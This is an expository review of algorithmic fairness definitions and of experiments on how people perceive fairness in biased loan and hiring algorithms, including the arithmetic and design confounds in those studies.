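# Fairness across groups and fairness to oneself: how people judge algorithmic decisions

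## What does it mean to be fair to groups, to individuals and to one's own group?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems treat people justly when they make or inform decisions about them. Banks use such systems to screen loan applicants, employers use them to sort job candidates, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Computer scientists write mathematical definitions of fairness and build models that satisfy them, while psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction ask people, often in online experiments, how fair they find a given system. These opinions matter in practice. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) describes an algorithm for predicting juvenile delinquency in St. Paul, Minnesota, that failed because of a public outcry over possible bias against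 children of color.

Someone who calls a lending system unfair may mean that it approves one group more readily than another, that it is biased against her own group, that it treated her worse than an applicant just like her, or only that she did not get the loan. Some of these complaints can be true while others are false, so when a researcher asks whether the system is fair, respondents may be answering four different questions.

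### One bank, two models

In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) ran an experiment in which people applied for loans from a fictional bank over several rounds. Applicants belong to a red group or a blue group, neither of which represents a race, gender or other real category. Each applicant has a credit score between 480 and 840, and 660 or more counts as high. The score represents the applicant's qualification, meaning how much they merit the loan by the bank's own standard. About half of each group has a high score.

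The bank's model looks at the score and then, in effect, tosses a weighted coin. In the unbiased version it approves a high-score applicant with a probability of 70% and a low-score applicant with a probability of 30%, whatever the colour. In the biased version a red applicant has a 90% chance with a high score and a 40% chance with a low one, while a blue applicant has 50% and 20%. (Gemalmaz and Yin call the two versions "fair" and "unfair", names that would settle in advance what is at issue.)

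If there are 100 red applicants and 100 blue ones, with 50 high scorers in each group, the biased model approves an average of 65 reds (45 high scorers and 20 low scorers) and 35 blues (25 high scorers and 10 low scorers).

| | Unbiased model, each group | Biased model, red | Biased model, blue | Biased model, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
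| False negative rate | 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 75% | 65% | 70% |

### Fairness across groups

Computer scientists usually call a system fair across groups when some statistic of its decisions is the same for each group. People disagree about which statistic it should be.

The simplest candidate is the approval rate. Equality here goes by the name of demographic parity or statistical parity:

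Pr(approval | red) = Pr(approval | blue)

The upright bar means "given that the applicant is". For the unbiased model, both sides of the equation equal 50%. For the biased model, they differ by 30 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. If reds repay their loans more often than blues, a bank that foresaw every default and lent to exactly the people who would repay would approve a higher share of reds, and so would violate parity.

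Their alternative is to compare mistakes, which requires a standard for the right decision. Hardt and colleagues use what later happened, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Gemalmaz and Yin's bank has no repayments, so the score has to be the standard, and the right decision is to approve applicants with high scores and refuse those with low scores. The two possible mistakes are therefore refusing an applicant with a high score and approving one with a low score.

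False positive rate = Pr(approval | low score)

False negative rate = Pr(refusal | high score)

Hardt and colleagues say that a model satisfies equalized odds when its false positive and false negative rates both match across the groups. Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, concerns only the people who merit the good decision, so it requires only that the false negative rates match. The biased model meets neither condition. Its false positive rate is 40% for reds and 20% for blues, and its false negative rate is 10% for reds and 50% for blues. A blue applicant with a high score is therefore five times as likely to be wrongly refused as a red applicant with the same score.

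A high false positive rate can help or harm one's own group, depending on the setting. At this bank, a false positive benefits the applicant, who gets money she did not qualify for. In court, it can mean that the system wrongly marks someone as a future criminal. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool in the American justice system. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS produced more false positives for Black defendants and more mistaken "low risk" labels for White defendants.

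Accuracy puts both kinds of error into one figure, and equal accuracy means:

Pr(right decision | red) = Pr(right decision | blue)

The biased model is right about 75% of reds and 65% of blues. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) calls equal accuracy across groups "overall accuracy equality", and adds that it is not commonly used because it does not distinguish accuracy for successes from accuracy for failures. Suppose the bank's model instead approved 90% of high-score reds and 50% of low-score reds, but 50% of high-score blues and 10% of low-score blues. It would be right 70% of the time in each group, yet it would lend to 70 reds and only 30 blues. This limitation matters for perception research because Wang and colleagues conveyed bias to their participants through overall error rates for men and women, age bands and races. Participants could see for which groups the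 algorithm erred more often, but not which groups the errors favoured.

Predictive value parity, another measure that *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists, compares the share of approved applicants in each group who merited approval. Under the biased model, that share is 45 of 65 reds (69%) and 25 of 35 blues (71%), so an auditor who inspected only the approved loans would find almost no difference between the groups. The disparity is in the refusals, which were correct for 30 of 35 reds but for only 40 of 65 blues. An auditor who looked only at the bank's totals would also miss the bias, because the biased and unbiased models have the same overall approval rate, error rates and accuracy.

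This arithmetic assumes that the two groups have the same base rate, here the share of applicants with high scores, but real groups often differ. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites COMPAS data in which police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White ones. If 80% of reds and 40% of blues had high scores and the bank used its unbiased model, the error rates would stay at 30% and the accuracy at 70% in each group, but the bank would approve 62% of reds and 46% of blues. Whether that is unfair seems to depend on why the scores differ. Tong and colleagues note that the gap in rearrests might itself reflect unequal policing or unrecorded crimes. In that case, the data used to judge which decisions were right would already reflect the injustice that the analyst is trying to detect.

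### Fairness to individuals

Hardt and colleagues call measures of this kind "oblivious". They require only three facts about each person (group, decision and correct answer), so an outsider can audit a bank without seeing how its model works. But the measures don't compare one applicant with another, so a bank can approve all groups at exactly the same rate and still refuse one applicant while approving another just like her.

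Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, built a definition out of such comparisons. Their principle is that people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar decisions. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the idea with Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency. In computer science this is what "individual fairness" means, and its formal version is short:

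D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible outcomes for person x. d measures how different x and y are for the purpose at hand, and is 0 when they are alike in every relevant respect. D measures how far apart their two sets of probabilities are. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, and D is the ordinary statistical distance, it equals the gap between the two people's chances of approval. The inequality means that the difference in how two people are treated can be no greater than the difference between them.

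Suppose a red applicant and a blue applicant both have a score of 700. If only the score is relevant, d is 0 and their chances must be identical. The unbiased model gives each of them 70%. The biased model gives one 90% and the other 50%, a gap of 0.4 where the limit is 0.

The definition can't be applied until somebody chooses d, and that choice can determine whether a model passes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which part of the distance between two candidates is the difference in their job experience, divided by the largest such difference in the data. The same method applied to credit scores would divide the difference by 360, the width of the bank's scale, so applicants with scores of 650 and 670 would be about 0.06 apart. But even the unbiased model gives one of them a 30% chance and the other 70%, a difference of 0.4, so it breaks the rule. If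 d instead depends only on whether scores are "high" or "low", with a distance of 1 between the two categories, the same model passes.

Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the similarity measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the assumption that a suitable measure is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) offers a partial remedy, in which a panel of experts scores the similarity of a small sample of pairs of people. This gives a weaker guarantee, because a sample cannot ensure that the fairness condition holds for every pair in the population.

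The main obstacle may be disagreement about which cases are alike, rather than a lack of expertise. Dwork and colleagues mention that some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which in effect changes the measure of similarity. If blue applicants had fewer chances to build up a credit record, one could argue that a blue applicant with 640 should be treated like a red applicant with 670. Two people can therefore agree that like cases deserve like treatment and still disagree about whether a particular bank provides it.

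### One's own group and one's own result

Own-group standing is whether the system favours, disfavours or treats equally the group that the person judging it belongs to. Because it depends on who is judging, an auditor would need to know that person's group to check it, which is not necessary for anything described so far.

Gemalmaz and Yin code unequal treatment of groups separately from its effect on a person's own group. One variable, "biased treatment", is 1 for everyone who faces the biased model. Two more, "advantaged" and "disadvantaged", record whether the bias favors or hurts the person's group. At the biased bank, red and blue applicants all score 1 on biased treatment, but red applicants also score 1 on advantaged, while blue applicants score 1 on disadvantaged. A red applicant and a blue applicant could both look at the approval rates of 65% and 35% and agree that the bank treats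 the groups unequally, even though the inequality helps the red applicant's group and hurts the blue applicant's.

Outcome favourability is narrower still. It is whether a person got the decision she wanted. It often matches own-group standing, but far from always. Of the 200 applicants at the biased bank, 35 are reds who are refused a loan although their group is favoured, and 35 are blues who get one although their group is disadvantaged. Together they make up more than a third of the applicants.

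Psychologists drew a related distinction long before anyone applied it to algorithms. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analytic review by Skitka and others, which found that outcome favourability can be distinguished empirically from outcome fairness. People can evidently be glad of a result and still doubt that they deserved it. In this tradition, outcome fairness depends on how the ratio of what a person gets out to what she puts in compares with the same ratio for others.

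A person's own prospects, as distinct from the result she gets, are the probability that someone in her group with her qualifications receives the favourable decision. At the biased bank, a blue applicant with a high score has prospects of 50%, and a red applicant with a low score has prospects of 40%. So a member of the disfavoured blue group can have better prospects than a member of the favoured red group, though either may or may not get the favourable decision.

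### Two meanings of "individual"

Wang and colleagues describe their experiment as covering "individual-level and group-level outcomes". The group-level outcome is whether the algorithm is biased against particular groups, and the individual-level outcome is whether its decision is favourable to the particular person. A computer scientist would probably take "individual-level" to refer to Dwork and colleagues' principle, which is a different idea.

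A decision rule can be individually fair in the computer-science sense and still give people unfavourable outcomes at what Wang and colleagues call the individual level. Suppose the bank scrapped its model and gave every applicant a 50% chance of a loan. Dwork and colleagues point out that a rule which assigns everybody the same probabilities always satisfies their condition for individual fairness, because it treats everyone the same. Yet about 100 of the 200 applicants would be refused a loan, which is an unfavourable individual-level outcome. The biased bank, by contrast, approves 20 reds with low scores. Their individual-level outcomes are favourable, but the rule is not individually fair, because it gave them twice the chance that blues with the same scores had.

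A finding that "individual" outcomes sway people more than "group" outcomes shows how people react to good or bad news for themselves. It is not evidence for or against the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. Calling the personal result "outcome favourability" is less likely to mislead.

### Perceived fairness

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a system is. Because it measures people's opinions, researchers can't calculate it from a table of approval rates.

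Researchers usually measure perceived fairness by asking people how much they agree with one or more statements. Wang and colleagues used six, each rated from 1 to 7, including "the process described is fair" and "the process described is fair to job-seekers". Gemalmaz and Yin adapted these statements to lending, had people rate each from 1 to 5, and added up the ratings for a total between 6 and 30. A one-point difference in that total is an average difference of only a sixth of a point per statement, which matters when comparing effects between the two experiments. Other teams have used a single question. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, lists examples with a five-point scale, including a study about COMPAS with 502 participants.

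The wording of the statements raises a further doubt, because Wang and colleagues' six include whether the process will lead to great hiring decisions and whether it will make mistakes, which are at least partly questions about competence. Answers to the six were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.91), so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest. But we can't infer from this which kind of fairness they had in mind. A participant who thought only about her own result could give the same ratings as one who had studied each group's error rates.

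Some work models perceived fairness mathematically, without surveying anyone. In *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, Charpentier (2025) assumes that a person perceives fairness when her chance of acceptance is at least as high as the average among the people she knows. Because this perception depends on whom she knows, Charpentier distinguishes it from fairness based on how the same person would fare with a different sensitive attribute. Whether people actually judge fairness this way is an empirical question.

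Tong and colleagues put such questions to 85 people, whose answers departed from the formal measures. Participants considered a hospital system that predicts cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one version, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the gap at 88% and 78%. When the separate models were equally accurate, or when participants had no information about them, they favoured systems with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed, participants tended to rate systems that preserved the difference as fairer, even though these systems fail the test of equal accuracy.

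The sample calls for some caution because Tong and colleagues recruited through the mailing lists of a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data science. People in these groups may be more likely than most to see an accuracy gap as a technical fact about the data. The participants were also observers rather than decision subjects, the people a system makes decisions about. They had no diagnosis of their own at stake, and because the races were labelled only A and B, they had no group of their own in the scenario.

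## How can an experiment tell these kinds of fairness apart?

To study decision subjects instead of observers, a researcher has to assign participants to groups and have them receive decisions themselves. But a model that favours a person's group also raises that person's own chances. When the bank switches to its biased model, a high-scoring red applicant's chance of a loan rises from 70% to 90%, while her group gains a 30-point lead over the blues in approval rates. If she rates the biased bank as fairer, she may be responding to her better odds or to her group's lead, and the researcher can't tell which from the rating alone.

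In 2022, after their first experiment with the loan game, Gemalmaz and Yin noted that the model had favoured a participant's group only by giving that group better prospects. They ran another experiment to separate being in the favoured group from having better prospects. Other researchers have used different designs, often to answer other questions. Each design removes some of the links between a participant's own result, their prospects, their group's standing and equality across groups, but leaves others in place.

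### Five designs

A researcher can isolate the effect of a person's own result by assigning it at random, as Wang and colleagues did. They told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, that an algorithm had reviewed their work history for a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. In fact, they randomly chose who passed and whether each worker saw a table of nearly equal error rates for different groups or one with large disparities, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Since the result did not depend on the table or the worker's ability, a reliable difference in fairness ratings between those who passed and those who failed must come from the result.

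This design provides little evidence about own-group standing. The table with disparities covered gender, age and race, so a white man over 45 would have seen error rates of 0.7% for white people, 2.6% for men and 9.8% for his age group. It is hard to tell whether the algorithm favours him, partly because error rates don't show whom the errors help. Wang and colleagues also did not code own-group standing. The table might change how people read their own result, since a woman who fails has more reason to suspect a mistake if the algorithm errs on 10.7% of women than if it errs on 6.3%. Crossing the two factors makes it possible to test for this, but the regressions Wang and colleagues report do not include the interaction between them.

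Randomly assigning people to a favoured or disfavoured group comes closer to isolating the effect of own-group standing. In the first loan experiment, chance made participants red or blue, so the two groups should not differ on average in background, politics or experience of discrimination. Comparing reds at the biased bank with participants at the unbiased bank therefore gives the causal effect of belonging to the favoured group. But that effect combines several advantages, including better odds of approval, a lead over the other group and, over several rounds, more approvals.

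To separate fairness across groups from fairness to oneself, Gemalmaz and Yin assigned every participant in their follow-up experiment to the red group and varied only the blue group's chances of getting a loan. Reds always had a 70% chance with a high score and a 30% chance with a low one. Blues had the same chances as reds in one condition, 50% and 20% in a second, and 90% and 40% in a third. If people cared only about their own prospects, they would rate all three banks alike, so any reliable difference has to come from the bank's treatment of blues. However, a bank that lends to more blues also lends to more people overall, so a red participant who gives a high rating to the bank that favours blues might simply like that it makes more loans.

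The table gives the average rates in both experiments, from the point of view of the participant.

| Condition | Own group approved | Other group approved | Own group's lead | Overall approval rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased bank (both experiments) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| First experiment, own group favoured | 65% | 35% | +30 | 50% | 70% |
| First experiment, own group disfavoured | 35% | 65% | −30 | 50% | 70% |
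| Follow-up, own group favoured | 50% | 35% | +15 | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| Follow-up, own group disfavoured | 50% | 65% | −15 | 57.5% | 72.5% |

People may react differently when a model disfavours a group they have belonged to all their lives than when it disfavours an invented colour group, so some researchers have used real identities. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) again used the loan game, and its Study 3 grouped participants by their own gender, with a biased model that favoured men. *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) also compared men and women, but its participants only imagined applying for a loan and received no decision.

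Experiments that use participants' real gender cannot assign it at random. Men and women may differ in how they rate any algorithm, biased or not, so men who face the biased model should be compared with men who face the unbiased one, and likewise for women. Utz's analysis allows for this, but the regression in Study 3 does not. It compares men favoured by the biased model with everyone at the unbiased bank, including women, and does not control for gender. In that regression, the men rated the biased model 0.23 points higher than the baseline. Compared with men at the unbiased bank, they rated it about half a point lower (18.9 against 19.4, before adjusting for other characteristics). Women rated the biased model 1.1 points lower than women at the unbiased bank rated theirs (17.3 against 18.4).

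The effect of own-group standing would be the difference between those two falls, or about 0.6 points. The published standard deviations and group sizes give that difference a standard error of about 1.1 points, so we can't tell from Study 3 whether the women reacted more strongly than the men.

The remaining design keeps the disadvantage the same and changes only who bears it. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 people in the United States to think of a friend of another race who resembled them in gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which an automated system treated one of the two worse, for example by offering loans at a higher interest rate. The worse treatment was randomly assigned to either the participant or the friend.

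Kim and colleagues included no version where the system treated both people equally. If participants find it less fair to lose than to see a friend lose, we can't tell whether losing lowered their ratings, coming out ahead raised them, or both. The scenarios also tie the participant's own result to how the system treats their race, because the only sign of how it treats a race is that one person did worse than one friend.

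An experiment can also remove the judge's personal stake. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2020) had participants play "bankers" and let an independent "spectator" move real earnings from one banker to the other. The team used the amount moved to measure how unfair the spectator found a bank's use of an algorithm. The spectator has no loan to win or group to defend, so self-interest doesn't affect the judgement, but this also means that the person judging is not someone the algorithm makes a decision about.

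### Why two equal groups are not enough

The trouble in the two loan experiments of 2022 is arithmetical, and a larger sample would not cure it. With two groups of equal size, the overall approval rate is the midpoint between the two groups' rates. One's own group must then lie above or below that midpoint by half the gap:

own prospects = overall approval rate + ½ × own group's lead

A group's chance equals the average chance plus half the group's lead over the other group, and this lead is negative for a disfavoured group. In the first experiment, favoured participants have a 65% chance, which is the 50% average plus half their 30-point lead. In the follow-up, favoured participants have a 50% chance, which is the 42.5% average plus half their 15-point lead. The equation also holds among applicants with the same score. High scorers in the favoured group have a 90% chance, which is the 70%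 average for all high scorers plus half their 40-point lead.

Fixing any two of these quantities therefore fixes the third. The first experiment held the overall approval rate constant, so prospects and lead moved together. The follow-up held prospects constant, so lead and overall rate moved in opposite directions. A researcher could also keep the lead at zero and vary how generous the bank is to everyone, but then prospects and the overall rate would rise and fall together.

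Two participants with quite different attitudes could give identical ratings to every bank whose applicants form two groups of equal size. Suppose one participant cares only about her own chance of a loan and gives the bank a point for each percentage point of it. The other ignores her own chance. She gives the bank a point for each percentage point of its overall approval rate, plus half a point for each percentage point by which her group's approval rate exceeds the other group's.

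Gemalmaz and Yin nevertheless estimated separate effects for all three factors in 2022 by pooling the data from both experiments. They could do this because they measured prospects by score as well as by group, and a high scorer has better prospects than a low scorer of the same colour at the same bank. Apart from small random differences between rounds, only this difference separates prospects from the other factors in the pooled data. So the estimated effect of prospects comes from comparing high and low scorers, who also differ in how much they merit a loan, and the pooled regression has no separate control for the score. The estimated effect of the overall approval rate is affected too, because it depends on how much the regression attributes to prospects. Gemalmaz and Yin present the analysis as exploratory, which seems right.

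Varying the relative sizes of the groups would break the dependence. If a participant's group makes up a share w of all applicants, the equation becomes:

own prospects = overall approval rate + (1 − w) × own group's lead

Suppose the bank approves 50% of the participant's group and 20% of the other. If her group makes up four fifths of the applicants, the overall approval rate is 44%. If it makes up one fifth, the rate is 26%. Her chance of approval and her group's lead are the same in both cases. The experiment has to vary the group sizes between conditions, because under any single split, even an unequal one, the two groups' approval rates determine the overall rate. A drawback is that some participants belong to a majority and others to a minority, which might also affect their judgement.

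A third group would also help. Suppose a bank receives applications from three equally large groups and approves 50% of reds and 35% of blues. Raising the approval rate for greens from 20% to 65% then raises the overall rate from 35% to 50% without changing the reds' prospects or their lead over the blues. But this works only if reds compare themselves with blues. If they compare themselves with all other applicants taken together, their lead changes whenever the greens' rate does, so it again changes along with the overall rate.

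We don't know which comparison people make. Charpentier argues that people feel unfairly treated only when they compare their outcomes with those of peers, in their own group or another. In the loan game, every participant saw charts for both groups after each application. Gemalmaz and Yin point out that outside the laboratory, people may know only how their own contacts fared. A researcher could keep the bank's decisions the same and vary which group's figures participants see. Participants would probably guess at the missing figures, so it would be wise to ask them for their estimates.

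### One set of ratings, coded twice

The analysis is also hard to interpret. In both papers, Gemalmaz and Yin ran one set of regressions with a single variable for bias across groups and another with two variables, "advantaged" and "disadvantaged", each measured against participants at the unbiased bank. These are not separate tests of whether people care about equality between groups and whether they care about their own group.

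But both versions use the same people and the same ratings. The average rating of a biased model is just the average among favoured participants combined with the average among disfavoured ones, each weighted by the number of people. If A is the number of favoured participants and D the number of disfavoured ones, then:

effect of a fair model ≈ −(A × effect of "advantaged" + D × effect of "disadvantaged") / (A + D)

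Without other variables in the regression this would be exact. Controls such as risk attitude and credit score make it approximate.

The published figures from 2024 support this. In Study 3, the 122 favoured men have a coefficient of +0.23 and the 89 disfavoured women have a coefficient of −1.38. The average weighted by group size is −0.45, and reversing the sign gives 0.45, the coefficient that Gemalmaz and Yin report for a fair model. The same calculation for their other three experiments gives 0.59, 0.34 and 1.46, compared with reported values of 0.59, 0.34 and 1.45.

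In Study 3, the equality coefficient is the women's reaction diluted by the men's, so the unreliable effect of equality (a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.46) and the reliable effect of being disfavoured (−2.65 to −0.16) are not separate findings. The equality coefficient also depends on the ratio of women to men in the sample. With the same reactions, it would have been about 0.58 with equal numbers of men and women, and about 1.06 with four women for every man. Because the equality interval reaches 1.46, the result is also compatible with a sizeable preference for the unbiased model.

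A null result for equality can hide reactions that point in opposite directions. In the first loan experiment of 2022, Gemalmaz and Yin found a coefficient of −0.12 for biased treatment, close to nothing, but it combines +0.57 for favoured participants with −0.68 for disfavoured ones. (Only the latter was statistically significant.)

The two attitudes predict different ratings. People who dislike a gap whichever side they are on should rate a biased model lower in both groups. People who care only about their own standing should rate it higher when it favours them and lower when it disfavours them. If people like being ahead as much as they dislike being behind, half the sum of the two coefficients measures the dislike of inequality, and half their difference measures the weight of one's own standing. In the 2022 figures, these are about −0.06 and 0.63, respectively.

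That assumption may well be false, because people often mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Without it, a one-sided pattern is ambiguous. If favoured participants' ratings do not change, they may not care about the gap, or they may like their advantage as much as they dislike the inequality.

### What the ratings measure

Even with a perfect design, the results would depend on what participants have in mind when they rate a system, and the common six-statement scale leaves this unclear. In the 2024 version, two statements are about great decisions and mistakes. The other four are about whether the system is fair, whether it is fair to loan applicants, whether it is fair for managing applications, and whether the resulting decisions will be fair. None is about whether the system is fair to the participant or treats the two groups equally.

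A red participant who thinks the system is fair to her but unfair to the blues has no way to express this. She may settle on the middle of the scale, just like someone with no opinion. Neutral answers to all six statements add up to 18, and in the 2024 experiments the average total for every combination of group and model lay between 17.0 and 19.8. Individual totals varied widely, so we shouldn't assume that most participants were indifferent. In the same survey, Gemalmaz and Yin asked participants to explain their view, and told anyone with a total of at least 15 that they seemed to find the system fair, although someone with a total of 15 leaned towards disagreement on average. Participants could correct this description, but some may have gone along with it.

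The two statements about quality cause a more specific problem in the 2022 follow-up experiment. As the table above shows, the bank that disfavoured the participants' group was also the most accurate, at 72.5%, because it made better decisions about blues. A participant who noticed this could give it a higher "fairness" total for making fewer mistakes. Gemalmaz and Yin found no significant relation between accuracy and the ratings. This is somewhat reassuring, but accuracy rose and fell with the approval rate in their design, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

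Separate questions can detect reactions that a general score misses. Utz asked participants whether the algorithm "disadvantages certain groups" and included three other items on general and procedural fairness. In her first experiment, bias changed the answers to the group question but had no significant effect on the average of the other three. When she made the disparity larger in a second experiment, bias changed the answers to the other items too.

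*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) offers a weaker example from a related question, the fairness of hiring in general. Telling participants that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups lowered their ratings of its procedural fairness by about 0.3 points, but not their ratings of its distributional, interpersonal or general fairness. The study tested four ratings, and the one that changed had a p-value of 0.03, so the result could easily be chance.

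Kim and colleagues came closest to asking about fairness to oneself with the question "How fair or unfair is this outcome for you?", but they asked it even when the victim was the participant's friend. A participant might then answer "fair" because she lost nothing, or "unfair" because she disapproved of what happened to her friend. A second question about fairness to the friend would have separated these two judgments.

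Some researchers agree that fairness judgements have several parts. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people judge both the particular decision and the system as a whole, and that individuals weight the dimensions of fairness differently. This framework is at an early theoretical stage and has yet to be tested quantitatively. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) suggested that future studies ask about separate dimensions of fairness.

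For the loan game, this could mean asking participants whether the bank is fair to them, whether it treats reds and blues equally, whether it treats people with the same score alike, and whether it makes good decisions. A general rating should probably come first, because a question about groups may draw participants' attention to a disparity they had overlooked.

Researchers also need to ask which group participants think the model favours. In Utz's first experiment, only 47.2% of those who saw the algorithm that favoured men recognised that it did, and 28.9% thought it favoured women. Her measure of bias was the share of borrowers who received a loan by mistake, and participants could easily take a higher share for men as a disadvantage to men. If half the participants misread the direction of the bias, a weak reaction may mean that they did not mind it or did not notice it.

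## Does a person's own result outweigh equality between groups?

People who lose a court case or miss a promotion often call the decision unfair, and psychologists have spent decades studying how much of that reaction is disappointment. Colquitt writes in *Organizational Justice* that hundreds of studies support distinguishing fairness from outcome favourability (how much the result benefits the person), but the two are related. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 209 litigants, in which those who got a favourable ruling thought the court officials fairer. They also cite the meta-analysis by Skitka and others, in which outcome favourability explained 24% of the variance in satisfaction with a task but only 7% in commitment to an organisation.

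Part of the link may come from how people choose between principles of fairness. Suppose one of two colleagues worked longer hours and the other got more done. Pay by the hour and pay by output are both defensible, and each colleague will tend to prefer whichever pays her more. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, use this idea, which they trace to Messick and Sentis, to explain why negotiations break down even when both sides could gain from a deal. They think this bias depends on ambiguity. When it is unclear who contributed what, people can sincerely believe the version that favours them. Someone who knows little about how an algorithm reached its decision faces similar ambiguity.

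The earlier evidence that Wang and colleagues review is mixed on whether people care more about their own result than about equality between groups. In one analysis, voters preferred a president who would treat demographic groups equally, whatever their own group. In an experiment on sharing resources, 75% went to the group when participants chose in public, but only 30% when they chose in private. Since people usually receive algorithmic decisions in private, Wang and colleagues predicted that a person's own result would matter more than bias against groups.

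### A pass, a fail and ten percentages

The researchers tested this in January and February 2019 with 590 American workers on Mechanical Turk, and analysed responses from the 579 who passed an attention check. The workers read how the organisation had developed the "Masters" algorithm, saw the table of error rates, and had to answer quiz questions correctly before continuing. They then said whether they expected to pass, submitted their worker IDs, and learned their results. The researchers revealed the deception only after the workers had rated the algorithm, so the workers had reason to take their results seriously.

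Failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25), and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, so these effects are about 0.69 and 0.26 standard deviations. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance.

Among workers who expected to pass, the regression predicts a rating of 4.5 from someone who passed and saw unequal error rates, but 3.9 from someone who failed and saw equal ones. An organisation that judges its algorithms by user feedback might therefore prefer a biased algorithm that approves most users to an unbiased one that rejects most. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how favourable each user's outcome was and adjusting for it in any such evaluation.

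The personal result and the bias leave most of the disagreement between participants unexplained. Adding the personal result to the regression raises the share of variance in ratings that it explains by about 12 percentage points, and adding the bias raises it by about 2. The full regression, which also includes the workers' expectations, explains only 18% of the variance.

### The outsourcing result

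The effect of bias on perceived fairness differed greatly depending on who participants were told had built the algorithm. Wang and colleagues told a third of them that an outside company had built it, a third that the organisation's own computer scientists had, and a third that these computer scientists had worked with other staff. They also varied how much the organisation disclosed, whether the algorithm used machine learning or hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. None of these descriptions had a significant effect on perceived fairness by itself, but some changed how people reacted to bias.

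The table combines the published coefficients into an effect for each kind of team, averaging over the other descriptions.

| Who built the algorithm | Effect of failing | Effect of unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Outside company | −1.16 | −1.05 |
| In-house computer scientists | −0.74 | −0.08 |
| In-house computer scientists and other staff | −1.15 | +0.02 |

Bias mattered almost as much as the personal result when an outside company had built the algorithm, but hardly at all when the organisation had built it. The overall figure of 0.40 averages these very different reactions, so it does not describe any of the three groups well.

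Wang and colleagues did not predict this pattern and tested ten interactions, so it warrants some caution. The two outsourcing terms (both p < 0.001) remain significant after correction for ten tests, but the transparency term (p < 0.05) does not. In that interaction, bias appeared to lower ratings by 0.49 points more when the organisation published details of the algorithm than when it published nothing.

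Wang and colleagues' explanations are guesses. People might assume that an in-house team had good reasons for uneven error rates, such as maximising overall accuracy, but doubt that an outside firm cared about the workers' interests. Publishing details might lead people to expect a fairer process, and so to judge a biased one more harshly. Whatever the reason, how people react to group bias seems to depend on whom they hold responsible for it. An experiment that describes only one kind of developer could therefore find that bias matters about as much as one's own result, or that it barely matters, depending on which kind it describes.

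### Are the two effects comparable?

Wang and colleagues compared the largest possible change in a worker's result, from fail to pass, with one moderate change in a table. In the biased version of the table, the error rates for men and women differed by 8.1 percentage points. If reactions grew in proportion to the disparities, the gap between men and women would have to be about 21 points, with the other gaps widened to match, to lower ratings as much as failing did. Wang and colleagues tried only one biased table, as they acknowledge, so we don't know whether reactions grow in proportion. Offering a less valuable qualification could also have changed which effect was larger.

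It would help to measure both factors in percentage points. A researcher could vary a participant's chance of approval and the gap between two groups' approval rates, then ask how large a gap people would tolerate for a better chance of approval. The loan game comes closer to this than a single pass or fail does, because it involves repeated decisions.

The presentation also favored the personal result. The worker read a short message about herself just before the rating questions. She had seen the table of ten percentages several steps earlier, and it didn't show whom the errors helped. The quiz ensured that she had taken in the description, but Wang and colleagues note that some participants may have forgotten details before giving their ratings. Showing the table again beside the rating questions would be an easy way to check whether this affected the ratings.

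The regression also controls for whether workers expected to pass, which removes any effect that bias had on ratings by making people more pessimistic. Wang and colleagues showed workers the error rates before asking what they expected, so the rates could have influenced the answers. One participant wrote that, as a woman over 54, she had at least two disadvantages with this system, and she expected to fail for that reason. The missing effect is probably small, though. Workers who expected to pass rated the algorithm about 0.66 points higher than those who did not, so even if the biased table had reduced the share who expected to pass by 20 percentage points, the missing effect would be only about 0.13 points.

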